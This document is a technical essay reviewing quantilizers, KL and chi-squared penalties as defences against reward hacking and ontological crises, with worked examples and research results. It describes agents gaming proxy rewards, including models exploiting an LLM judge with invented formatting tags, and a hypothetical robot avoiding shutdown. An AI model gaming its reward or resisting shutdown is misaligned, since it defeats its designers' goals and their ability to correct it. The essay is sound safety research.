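Chance explains most of the quantilizer's results. A random choice among the goal tiles and one false tile has an expected true reward of 0.72 with four goal tiles, 0.6 with two and 0.45 with one. With one goal tile, the quantilizer did worse than chance predicts. Its average observed reward at a threshold of 0.8 was 0.979, so it must have ended on the false tile in nearly every run. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varied with the number of goal tiles, but they don't explain this shortfall. Results varied a lot between runs because each run depended largely on which tile the agent picked.

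In most real tasks an agent can't collect reward by staying in one state. Sampling from the highest-scoring policies may not help, because most of them may reach the same false reward by different routes. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general quantilizer that samples policies with different sources of reward, but they consider it impractical because it needs too much data and computation.

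Carey's 2019 experiments used human play as the base distribution. Carey compared quantilizers, which imitated only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. In Mountain Car, the proxy was how far right the car was, and the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In Hopper, a simulated robot was rewarded for leaning forward, which correlated with good movement in human play, but the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely.

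The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games, but they mostly failed to beat the imitator, which copies people and ignores the proxy. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, and quantilizers with larger fractions did about as well as the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines", but the maximizer is the only baseline it consistently outperformed.

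The result in Video Pinball is surprising because that is the only one of the three games where the quantilizer's guarantee applies. A lack of data may partly explain the result. Carey had 380 recorded games of Video Pinball, so the top 1% is only about four games, compared with about 38 in Hopper.

### Rare errors of enormous size

Kwa and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of the true utility and an error. They show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of it exceeding a value *t* falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *t*. Extreme errors are then rare, but not rare enough for the penalty to stop training from favouring outputs that have them.

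For example, suppose that under the base model the probability of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*². A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a million responses. A model that raises this to 1% of responses gains at least 10 in average reward, for a divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses, it again gains at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.00015. With even higher and rarer rewards, the model can reach any average reward for almost no penalty. If the probability of a reward above *t* were e^(−*t*) instead, raising rewards above 1,000 to 1% of responses would take a divergence of about 10.

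If these extreme rewards come from errors, the model's true utility can stay at about the base model's level while its reward goes to infinity. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. Their theorem describes a failure to improve on the base model, which need not be a disaster despite the name. It also shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them.

Quantilizing doesn't make such a reward useful either. Shrinking *q* means accepting only responses above an increasingly high reward threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that this eventually brings the average true utility back to the base model's level if the reward's errors are independent of the true utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail.

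If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, the true utility rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty, provided it has no maximum. To find out whether errors are light-tailed in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a normal curve, which is light-tailed. The researchers also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

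This is reassuring about extreme errors in those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Light tails also aren't enough to prevent reward hacking if the errors depend on the true utility, and Kwa and colleagues think they do. They cite earlier experiments in which true performance fell as training continued, although the reward models Kwa's team tested looked light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain the success of RLHF.

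Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, which also caps the density ratio. But a cap can make the proxy worse. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to account for huge gains or losses.

### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

A penalty on actions can also fail to account for where those actions lead. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes actions very similar to the trusted policy's, but over time the patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range.

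Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. They also replace KL divergence with *χ²* divergence, which is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1. This penalizes very unlikely states and actions much more heavily because it uses the density ratio itself rather than its logarithm. The *χ²* penalty is also closer to a quantilizer's limit, since the divergence is at most 1/*q* − 1 if the density ratio never exceeds 1/*q*.

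Their theorem assumes that the proxy has a correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²)*χ²*)).

Suppose a new policy raises the proxy by 1.6 standard deviations and has a *χ²* divergence of 4. If *r* is 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If *r* is 0.6, the theorem guarantees only that the true reward doesn't fall. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a bound.

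They tested the penalties in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and an agent without a penalty blocked motorway on-ramps so that the cars already on the road could go faster. A pandemic simulator had a proxy that left out the political cost of some decisions. The other settings were the insulin controller, a chatbot with a small reward model as the proxy for a larger one, and a gridworld where a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered. The median true rewards over five random seeds were as follows, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

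| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, *χ²* penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

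Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. In the glucose and pandemic settings, the penalty on actions achieved little or nothing more, while the penalty on states and actions did better. For the chatbot, penalizing actions is the same as penalizing states because each episode is a single response, so the small gain there comes from using *χ²*.

These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, but designers can't choose the weight this way unless they can measure the true reward. The theorem suggests a weight equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − *r*²), which is also the starting point of *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). But designers would have to estimate *r*. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimizing a proxy becomes harmful. The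 *χ²* and occupancy penalties make choosing a weight easier because they performed well over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions.

### When the hack is too close to the intended behaviour

In some cases there may be no good penalty weight. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, using four gridworlds with ten random seeds each. For each seed they trained a safe policy in a version of the world without the hack, a hacking policy on the observed reward, and an intended policy on the true reward. They calculated whether any penalty weight would rank the intended policy above the other two.

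Suppose the safe policy has an observed reward of 10, the intended policy 14 and the hack 30. The intended policy is at a distance of 2 from the safe one, and the hack at a distance of 3. The intended policy beats the safe one only if the penalty weight is below 2, but it beats the hack only if the weight is above 16, so no weight works. If the hack were at a distance of 20, any weight between about 0.9 and 2 would work. A penalty can therefore make the intended policy score highest only if the hack is far enough from trusted behaviour, compared with the intended policy, to offset its higher reward.

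Opryshko and colleagues turned the learned values into behaviour in two ways. Under the "soft" rule, the agent favours actions with higher values. Under the "greedy" rule, it usually takes the best action but has a 5% chance of choosing at random. The table gives the percentage of seeds for which some weight works:

| Rule and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
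|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √*χ²* | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, √*χ²* | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

No weight works in Rocks and Diamonds. A switch in that environment changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while a diamond is worth only +1.

The calculation ranks three existing policies and doesn't train any agents with a penalty. A penalized agent might find a fourth policy that avoids the hack and makes part of the intended improvement. This could explain why Laidlaw and colleagues got good results in a tomato gridworld while few seeds pass in Tomato Watering. However, the two papers also use different trusted policies. The table is stronger evidence that a penalty can block the full improvement than that a penalty can't prevent hacking.

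Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require staying near a safe policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how it would behave if it learned from the experience and if it didn't. It rejects the experience if learning from it would lead to behaviour that scores lower by the agent's current estimate of value. The method did about as well as training on the true reward in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. However, it needs initial data without any hacks, and it made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. The agent also can't reject a hack it already values. In five of the seven tasks, freezing a reward model trained on the initial data worked as well as this method.

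### What the protection costs

A KL penalty can be expensive when the reward is already hard to hack. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Either a rule or another language model judged the answers. The percentages of correct answers on the test problems were:

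| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points and had almost no effect on the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. Models without a penalty learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

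*Gradient regularization*, which Ackermann and colleagues propose, penalizes how steeply the average reward changes as the model's parameters change. They argue that hacks often occur at narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in behaviour loses most of the reward. The method steers training towards flatter regions without limiting how far the model moves from its original behaviour. In RLHF, a model with 3 billion parameters beat reference responses 59.2% of the time with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

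These models are small, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a hack on a flat part of the proxy. The method also does not limit the density ratio, so it has no guarantee about hidden costs like a quantilizer's. It may get better performance out of a flawed reward without being safer when the reward's errors could be disastrous.

Staying close to a trusted policy also sacrifices more improvement when that policy is further from what the designers want. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and glucose tests, the *χ²* penalty on states and actions kept about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic test, it kept only 11%. For Goodhart failures, the experiments give stronger evidence that these penalties can prevent a collapse than that they can achieve most of the possible improvement, and even preventing a collapse depends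 on choosing a suitable weight.

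## Does the guarantee hold when the goal no longer refers to what it did?

No published work seems to argue directly that quantilization does or doesn't protect an agent in an ontological crisis. The two subjects have mostly separate literatures. LessWrong's overview presents quantilizers as a way to reduce harm from Goodhart's law and from specification gaming, which means scoring well on a stated goal without doing what the designers wanted. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper starts from a utility function that leaves something out, such as that of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Posts on LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page cover topics such as a typology of crises and the building blocks of ontologies. Demski and Garrabrant discuss both in one survey, but they put ontological crises under models of the world and quantilization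 under delegation, and they don't ask what a quantilizer would do in a crisis.

The answer therefore has to come from Taylor's theorem, and it depends on what "hidden cost" means.

### If hidden cost means real damage

The proof of Taylor's bound uses only the quantilizer's limit on the density ratio, and the utility function doesn't affect that limit. Suppose an agent's utility function is *U* before a crisis and *U*′ afterwards, where *U*′ could be a good translation of *U*, a bad one or a list of random numbers. A quantilizer that ranks actions by *U*′ still satisfies

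*Q*′(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q*,

so its expected hidden cost is still at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.

The guarantee holds if the hidden cost is real damage, because an action does the same damage however the agent describes it. Taylor's theorem already allows for the worst possible utility function, so it covers any that an ontological crisis could produce.

The base distribution also has to remain safe, which is a separate problem if people judged it safe using the old model. The bound covers every possible ranking, but only if the agent produces one. If its program can't evaluate *U*′ at all, it might stop, or its other routines might carry on without a goal to direct them.

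Even when the bound holds, a crisis can make a quantilizer much more harmful. Under the old goal, the agent may have avoided dangerous actions, which kept its expected harm far below the bound. After the crisis, its expected harm can rise to the bound.

### De Blanc's corridor

An agent that translates its goal well might avoid this increase. De Blanc's method starts with an old model and a new model of the same environment. Each has a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. When the agent acts, the model moves to another state with some probability, and the new state determines how likely each observation is. Both models have the same possible actions and observations, because these depend on the agent's motors and sensors, not on its theories. A quantilizer's base distribution over motor commands therefore remains well defined when the model changes.

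The goal translation is a map *φ* that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the old states it maps to. If a new state maps with probability 0.7 to an old state with utility 10, and with probability 0.3 to one with utility 0, its utility is 7.

De Blanc looks for *φ* together with a second map, from the old states to the new ones. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. For example, the agent should be able to predict the result of moving left in the new model by translating its state into the old model, moving left there and translating the result back. De Blanc measures the errors in such predictions with KL divergence, adds them up over all actions and observations in both directions, and chooses the maps with the smallest total. The method doesn't use the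 names of the states, and two models with the same structure should match exactly.

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

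De Blanc ran a simple search program 10 times, found several different maps, and kept the best one. That map matches the two new end cells with the two old end cells, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third cells. The translated goal gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other cell a utility of 0, which agrees with most people's intuitions.

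A goal at one end is an easy case, because the agent can see the ends. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. It's unclear whether those utilities are right, or what the right ones would be. Translating the middle cell into the old model and back returns the middle cell only 28% of the time. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't computationally practical for large models, so an advanced agent could easily end up with a worse translation than this one.

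### A quantilizer with a mistranslated goal

De Blanc doesn't discuss quantilizers, but we can extend his corridor example to show what a quantilizer would do with a bad translation of its goal. He allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might aim for the cell one step from the right end, because the corridor is longer than expected. Suppose the agent adopts this reading, perhaps because its program stored the goal as "the fourth cell from the left", and that the fourth cell has a weak floor and ending there does 16 units of damage.

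The agent starts at the left end and picks one of 16 sequences of four moves, all equally likely under the base distribution. Only left, right, right, right ends in the fourth cell, since the first move hits the wall and uses up a turn. Moving right four times ends in the fifth cell, and the other 14 sequences end to the left of both cells.

The base distribution picks the damaging sequence one time in 16, so its expected cost is 1. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 ranks that sequence first and takes it with probability (1/16)/(1/8), or one half. Its expected cost is 8, which equals Taylor's bound. A maximizer always takes the sequence, so its cost is 16.

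The other 15 sequences all have the same utility. If the quantilizer shares the remaining probability equally among them, the results are as follows:

| Agent | Chance of ending in the fourth cell | Expected cost | Chance of reaching the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |
| Quantilizer, correct translation | 1/30 | 0.53 | 1/2 |
| Quantilizer, wrong translation | 1/2 | 8 | 1/30 |
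| Maximizer, correct translation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximizer, wrong translation | 1 | 16 | 0 |

The wrong translation makes the quantilizer's expected cost 15 times what it would be with the correct one. It also makes the quantilizer reach the right end only about half as often as the base distribution does. The designers would do better to discard the goal and let the agent imitate the base distribution, but they would first have to know that the translation had failed.

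The bound still holds, and the quantilizer does half as much damage as the maximizer. The reduction is no greater because the damaging sequence has a probability of 1 in 16 under the base distribution. It would be much greater if that sequence were rare.

### If hidden cost means an error in the goal

In Taylor's other interpretation of the theorem, the hidden cost is the amount by which the proxy overestimates an action's true value. The theorem then guarantees that the expected true value is at least the expected proxy score minus *k*/*q*, where *k* is the limit on the proxy's average error under the base distribution. An ontological crisis replaces the proxy, and the same limit may not hold for the new one.

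The corridor shows this too. Let the true value be 16 at the right end, −16 in the fourth cell and 0 elsewhere. A correctly translated proxy gives 16 to the right end and 0 to every other cell. It overrates the damaging sequence by 16 and is right about the other 15, so its average error is 1. With *q* = 1/8, the quantilizer's expected proxy score is 8. Subtracting the average error divided by *q* gives a guaranteed expected true value of at least 8 − 8 = 0. The actual expected value is about 7.5.

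The mistranslated proxy gives 16 to the fourth cell and 0 to the rest. It overrates the damaging sequence by 32 and underrates four moves to the right by 16, which raises its average error, *k*, to 3. Designers who still believe that *k* is 1 would expect a true value of at least 0, but the actual value is about −7.5. If they knew that *k* was 3, they would calculate a minimum of −16, which is correct but would only give them a reason to switch the agent off.

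The agent's own expected score is 8 with either proxy, so a record of its scores wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Carey's version of the theorem limits only the average *net* difference between the true value and the proxy, so a designer who checks only that average can also miss a wrong translation. In the corridor, the average is −1 with both the correct translation and the wrong one, because under the wrong one the 16 units of hidden benefit at the right end offset half of the 32 units of hidden loss in the fourth cell. But the largest hidden benefit rises from 0 to 16, and when Carey's formula includes this increase, the guaranteed value drops from 0 to −112.

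A better check would be to sample ordinary actions, score them with the translated goal and compare the scores with people's judgements. In the corridor, the wrong translation misjudges two of the 16 sequences. A random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 74% of the time. This check can catch a translation that is often wrong about ordinary actions, but it's likely to miss one that is wrong about only one in a million.

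Neither interpretation protects usefulness through a crisis. A limit on real damage never guaranteed usefulness, and the minimum true value is only worth having if the new goal is roughly right about ordinary actions, which a crisis puts in doubt.

### A diamond maximizer built on classical atoms

The corridor agent at least gets a goal that applies to its new model. Other agents might keep the old goal without translating it. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of specifying a program that makes as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, so the problem leaves out the complexity of human values. In a simplified version, the agent doesn't have to reason about itself or about others that can predict it. Arbital suggests the main remaining difficulty is then linking the goal to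 the agent's model of the world.

Programmers who knew only classical physics might make an agent consider simulated universes of indivisible atoms, find the ones that fit its observations, and count the carbon atoms there that have four carbon neighbours. If the agent then got evidence that atoms have nuclei, the common-sense response would be to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and to count those instead. This step is called *utility rebinding*. De Blanc's method does something similar for small models, but nobody has a general formula for it.

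Without rebinding, the agent acts only for the sake of very improbable worlds that still contain fundamental atoms, such as an outer universe whose computer simulates the physics the agent observes.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives to these worlds, and let *D*(*a*) be the amount of diamond it expects in them if it takes action *a*. If its actions don't affect *p*, the expected utility of *a* is

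*p* × *D*(*a*).

A quantilizer ranks actions by this number. Multiplying every action's score by the same *p* doesn't change their order, so the quantilizer behaves the same whether *p* is one half or one in a trillion. It can become almost certain that atoms have nuclei and still choose all its actions by how they would score in worlds where atoms don't.

It's hard to predict which actions a quantilizing diamond agent would favour. Suppose its base distribution is what technicians do in a factory that makes synthetic diamonds, such as adjusting presses and ordering graphite. These actions probably differ very little in their effects on a computer outside the universe, but the agent will still rank some of them highest. If it thinks unusual patterns of electricity use might affect the outer computer, a 0.1-quantilizer will favour the technicians' actions that produce such patterns, but it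 will take each of them at most ten times as often as the technicians do. A maximizer has no such limit, so it might build an enormous transmitter, which no technician would do.

The factory's output would then depend on how these actions happen to affect real diamond production. If the ranking is unrelated to real diamonds, the agent will on average make about as many as the technicians. The designers would accept up to ten times the base distribution's hidden cost without getting more diamonds.

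Only exact ties can return a quantilizer to its base distribution. If the agent gave the old physics a probability of exactly zero, every action would have the same utility, and a quantilizer that shares probability among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities would behave just like the technicians. Rounding can also produce ties. A program that uses double-precision arithmetic stores 1 + 10⁻²⁰ as 1, so it would treat those two utilities as equal, but it stores 10⁻²⁰ and 2 × 10⁻²⁰ as different numbers and would rank them. Whether the agent returns to trusted behaviour could therefore depend on whether its programmers gave a universe without diamonds a utility of 1 or 0.

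Designers could create ties by treating any two utilities within some tolerance as equal. The bound would still hold, since it holds for every ranking. But the designers would have to set the tolerance before the crisis, without knowing how large the differences in utility would be afterwards.

Goal translation can also produce ties. Suppose an agent believes that a road has 10 positions, each worth one more than the last. It then learns that the road has 100 positions, and its translation maps each block of ten new positions to one old position. All ten positions in the last block now have the same utility, so an agent that shares probability among ties will spread its choices over the whole block instead of going to the very end. That might be a harmless loss of precision, or a mistake if the designers wanted the agent to go as far as possible, and the old utility function doesn't determine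 which it is.

### Rankings and magnitudes

An agent with a KL penalty responds to the size of utility differences as well as their order. Suppose two actions are equally likely under the base distribution and one scores 5 higher. With a penalty weight of 1, the agent is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to choose the higher-scoring action. If a crisis shrinks the gap to 0.005, the ratio falls to about 1.005, and the agent almost returns to its base distribution. In the diamond example, this happens when *p* falls to one in a thousand.

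A crisis can also widen the gaps between actions' scores. The hypothetical outer universe has to be big enough to contain a computer that simulates ours, so it might contain far more matter that the agent could turn into diamond. If the amounts at stake are a million times larger and *p* is one in a thousand, a gap of 5 becomes 5,000. A KL-penalized agent with a penalty weight of 1 would then act almost exactly like a maximizer, choosing the top-scoring action even if it is extremely rare under the base distribution. The quantilizer would behave the same way as before, because the ranking of actions hasn't changed.

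The table compares the agents' expected costs in the mistranslated corridor when the fourth cell's utility exceeds that of the other cells by various amounts. The base distribution has a cost of 1, the penalty weight is 1, and *q* is 1/8. Each agent splits probability equally among tied sequences.

| Utility gap | Maximizer | Quantilizer | KL penalty | KL penalty with density ratio capped at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
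| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 16 | 8 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 14.5 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

The agent in the last column combines the two methods. It follows the KL formula but never takes any sequence more than eight times as often as the base distribution does. It moves back toward trusted behaviour when the utility differences become tiny, and it still satisfies Taylor's bound when they become huge. Its expected cost is the lowest or tied for lowest in every row, although its goal is just as wrong as the other agents' goals.

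A *χ²* penalty also responds to magnitudes, but its density ratio rises in proportion to utility instead of exponentially. In the corridor, with the same penalty weight of 1, its expected cost is about 3.3 for a gap of 5 and 16 for a gap of 5,000. Inflated values can therefore make it fail too, though they have to be more inflated.

The drift back to trusted behaviour depends on details that designers may not think of as safety features. For example, developers might reasonably rescale the agent's utilities to always have the same spread, so that one penalty weight stays useful across many tasks. After a crisis, this rescaling would enlarge the tiny differences in utility that remain and restore the agent's preferences to full strength.

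The way the agent represents its uncertainty also matters. One diamond agent might assign nearly all its probability to universes with nuclei and give them all the same utility. Another might be unable to represent such universes and put all its probability on the outer computer. As maximizers, the two behave identically, because the nuclear universes don't affect the first agent's choices. They also behave identically as quantilizers with the same base distribution. With a KL penalty, however, the first agent multiplies its utility differences by a tiny *p* and drifts back to trusted behaviour, while the second doesn't scale its utility differences down and keeps pursuing the outer universe's diamonds. Designers who rely on this drift therefore need an agent that can recognize that its old ontology is probably false.

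### Flat, arbitrary and nearly right goals

Mild optimization most easily handles an ontological crisis that leaves every action with exactly the same utility. A KL-penalized agent then returns to the base distribution, and so does a quantilizer if it breaks ties in proportion to base probability.

Exact ties are probably rare in an agent that is uncertain about many things. Even if its new goal depends on events it can't control, such as the exact positions of molecules in the air, the agent may assign a small probability to being able to control them, or to learning how. A maximizer then has a reason to gather resources to find out. So does a quantilizer, since even a tiny advantage affects its ranking, but it can raise the probability of gathering resources to at most 1/*q* times the base level.

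If the crisis makes the ranking arbitrary, the agent may be less safe than its base distribution, even though some of its favoured actions will be better than average and others worse. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a reason to think so. In one of its examples, Pac-Man dies if he goes left, and if he goes right he can reach either a cherry or an apple. For every set of utilities that makes death the best outcome, swapping the numbers gives two others that make one of the fruits best. Staying alive is therefore best under most goals, and the paper proves similar results for many ways of making decisions, including a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution.

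We can adapt the example to a robot that staff switch off at closing time. Its trusted behaviour is to accept being switched off 99.9% of the time, go to the workshop 0.05% of the time and go to the storeroom 0.05% of the time. After an ontological crisis, it ranks these three outcomes at random. A maximizer avoids being switched off whenever one of the two rooms ranks first, which happens two thirds of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer avoids it 0% of the time if being switched off ranks first, 0.5% if it ranks second and 1% if it ranks last, for an average of 0.5%.

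So with the arbitrary goal, the quantilizer avoids being switched off five times as often as its base distribution does, even though the goal has no particular connection with staying on. The limit is still very valuable here, because a 0.5% chance of avoiding shutdown is much better than a 67% chance. This benefit depends on a base distribution of trusted behaviour. With a uniform distribution over the three outcomes, the robot would avoid being switched off two thirds of the time even without a goal.

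An arbitrary goal can't make an agent reliably useful, however mildly the agent pursues it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* compares limited agents with an "uninformed" policy, which does best on average over the rewards the designers might have intended. A suitable proxy can help a limited agent do better than this policy because it carries some information about the true reward. If the goal is unrelated to the true reward, the agent lacks that information and can't do better on average than the uninformed policy at any level of optimization pressure.

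Mild optimization can preserve usefulness if the new goal is close to the intended one. Suppose a temperature agent now optimizes the reading on a thermometer instead of the warmth of the room. One trusted action in 1,000 warms only the thermometer, for example by moving it next to a cup of tea, and that action scores highest. A maximizer always chooses it. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses it 10% of the time, and otherwise raises the reading by warming the room.

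Here the crisis has become an ordinary Goodhart failure, and both readings of Taylor's theorem can apply. The thermometer agrees with the warmth of the room in nearly all ordinary cases, so its average error under the base distribution is small, and the agent still does most of what its designers wanted. The fourth cell of the corridor is only one step from the intended goal, but a quantilizer with that cell as its goal does worse than the base distribution. The result depends on how well the new goal ranks the actions that people normally take, and a goal that sounds close to the original can still rank them badly.

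## What if the trusted behaviour was judged safe under an outdated model of the world?

Taylor's bound limits a quantilizer's expected harm to a multiple of the harm that the base distribution does now. But designers trust a base distribution based on how harmful they thought it was when they chose it. If they relied on a model of the world that turned out to be wrong, the bound can hold and still protect very little.

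### Fifty harmful actions instead of one

In the thousand-action example, one action caused 1,000 units of hidden harm, so the base distribution's expected harm was 1 and a 0.1-quantilizer's was at most 10. Suppose 50 of the actions now cause 1,000 units each. The base distribution's expected harm rises to 50, and the quantilizer's bound rises to 500. If all 50 rank in the top 100, the quantilizer picks one of them half the time, and its expected harm equals the bound.

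The old *q* can also become a very bad choice. With utilities from 1 to 1,000 and the harmful action ranked first, the best fraction was about 0.045. A quantilizer with that fraction now chooses among 45 actions, all of them harmful. Its average utility is 978 and its hidden cost is 1,000, for a net result of −22, while imitating the base distribution gives 450.5. The best fraction is now about 0.32, with a net result of 684, but designers can find it only if they know the base cost has risen.

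KL penalties have the same weakness. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker, finds that a KL limit ensures hacking is rare when both the limit and the reference policy's own chance of hacking are small. For example, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.1 from the reference policy can raise a 0.1% chance of hacking to about 3.7%, and a 5% chance to about 17%.

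The base cost may have risen because the world changed, or it may have been high all along. In the 1840s, doctors at a maternity clinic in Vienna went from dissecting corpses to delivering babies without disinfecting their hands, and many of the mothers died of childbed fever. The doctors' theories of disease did not include germs, so they blamed the deaths on other causes. A quantilizer that used their ordinary behaviour as its base distribution would have satisfied Taylor's bound, but the bound would have limited harm only relative to a death rate that nobody connected with that behaviour.

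Inspecting more of the base distribution doesn't necessarily help. A random sample of 60 of the thousand actions has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50 harmful ones, but an inspector whose model of the world leaves out the cause of the harm may examine a harmful action and approve it.

### Motor commands, plans and predictions of people

MIRI warns that quantilization depends strongly on how designers specify the base distribution. They could define it over physical outputs, over plans described in the agent's concepts, or as a learned model of what people do. A change of ontology affects each definition differently.

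A distribution over motor commands or other physical outputs stays well defined, as in de Blanc's corridor, but it is hard to judge whether such a distribution is safe. The same arm movement can pour water harmlessly into a sink or destructively over a computer, so the probabilities have to depend on the situation. To avoid using the agent's concepts, designers would have to make the probabilities depend on raw sensor readings, and nobody can tell that a table of sensor readings and motor commands is safe just by looking at it. They need a theory of what the commands do, and that theory can be out of date.

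A distribution over plans, such as "order graphite" or "go to the third cell", is much easier for people to check. But the words in the plans can lose their referents just as the words in the goal can, so the agent has to translate its base distribution too.

De Blanc's corridor shows how much damage this can do. In the earlier version of the example, the base distribution was over sequences of motor commands, and the sequence that ended on the weak floor in the new fourth cell had probability 1/16. Suppose instead that the base distribution covers four plans, one for standing in each of the old cells, and gives each probability 1/4. The agent learns that there are five cells and translates "the third cell" as the new fourth one, which is roughly how de Blanc's map matches them. The damaging plan now has probability 1/4, so the expected damage under the base distribution is 4 instead of 1.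 A quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 and the mistranslated goal takes that plan every time and does 16 units of damage, as a maximizer would. Taylor's bound is 32, which is more damage than any plan in the corridor can do.

A new vocabulary can also change the probabilities without mistranslating anything. Suppose a program gives equal probability to every plan it can describe, and one of its ten plans is dangerous. If the agent adopts a new ontology and now distinguishes 91 versions of the dangerous plan and only one version of each of the others, the dangerous plan's share rises from 10% to 91%. Trivial variations can't make a plan more likely when the base distribution is fixed, but here the distribution depends on how finely the agent distinguishes plans.

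A learned model of human behaviour avoids fixed definitions by predicting what a person would do next from what has happened so far. If the model is very accurate, though, the quantilizer may have few alternatives to choose from. When the model predicts with 99.9% confidence that a person will take a particular action, a 0.1-quantilizer can do anything else at most 1% of the time. Designers could get more variety by asking what the person would do under slightly different conditions, such as with the options listed in a different order or in a slightly warmer room. These changes make some decisions worse, such as whether to wear a jacket.

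If the model is inaccurate, the rare actions it predicts may come from its errors rather than from anything the person would do. A quantilizer searches those rare actions for high scores. These actions matter most in unfamiliar situations, where the model has the least evidence about people.

### Why an imitator allows what a person would never do

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, analyse this problem for agents with a KL limit. Their base policy is a *Bayesian imitator*, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how the trusted person behaves, weighting each by its prior plausibility and how well it predicted the person's past actions.

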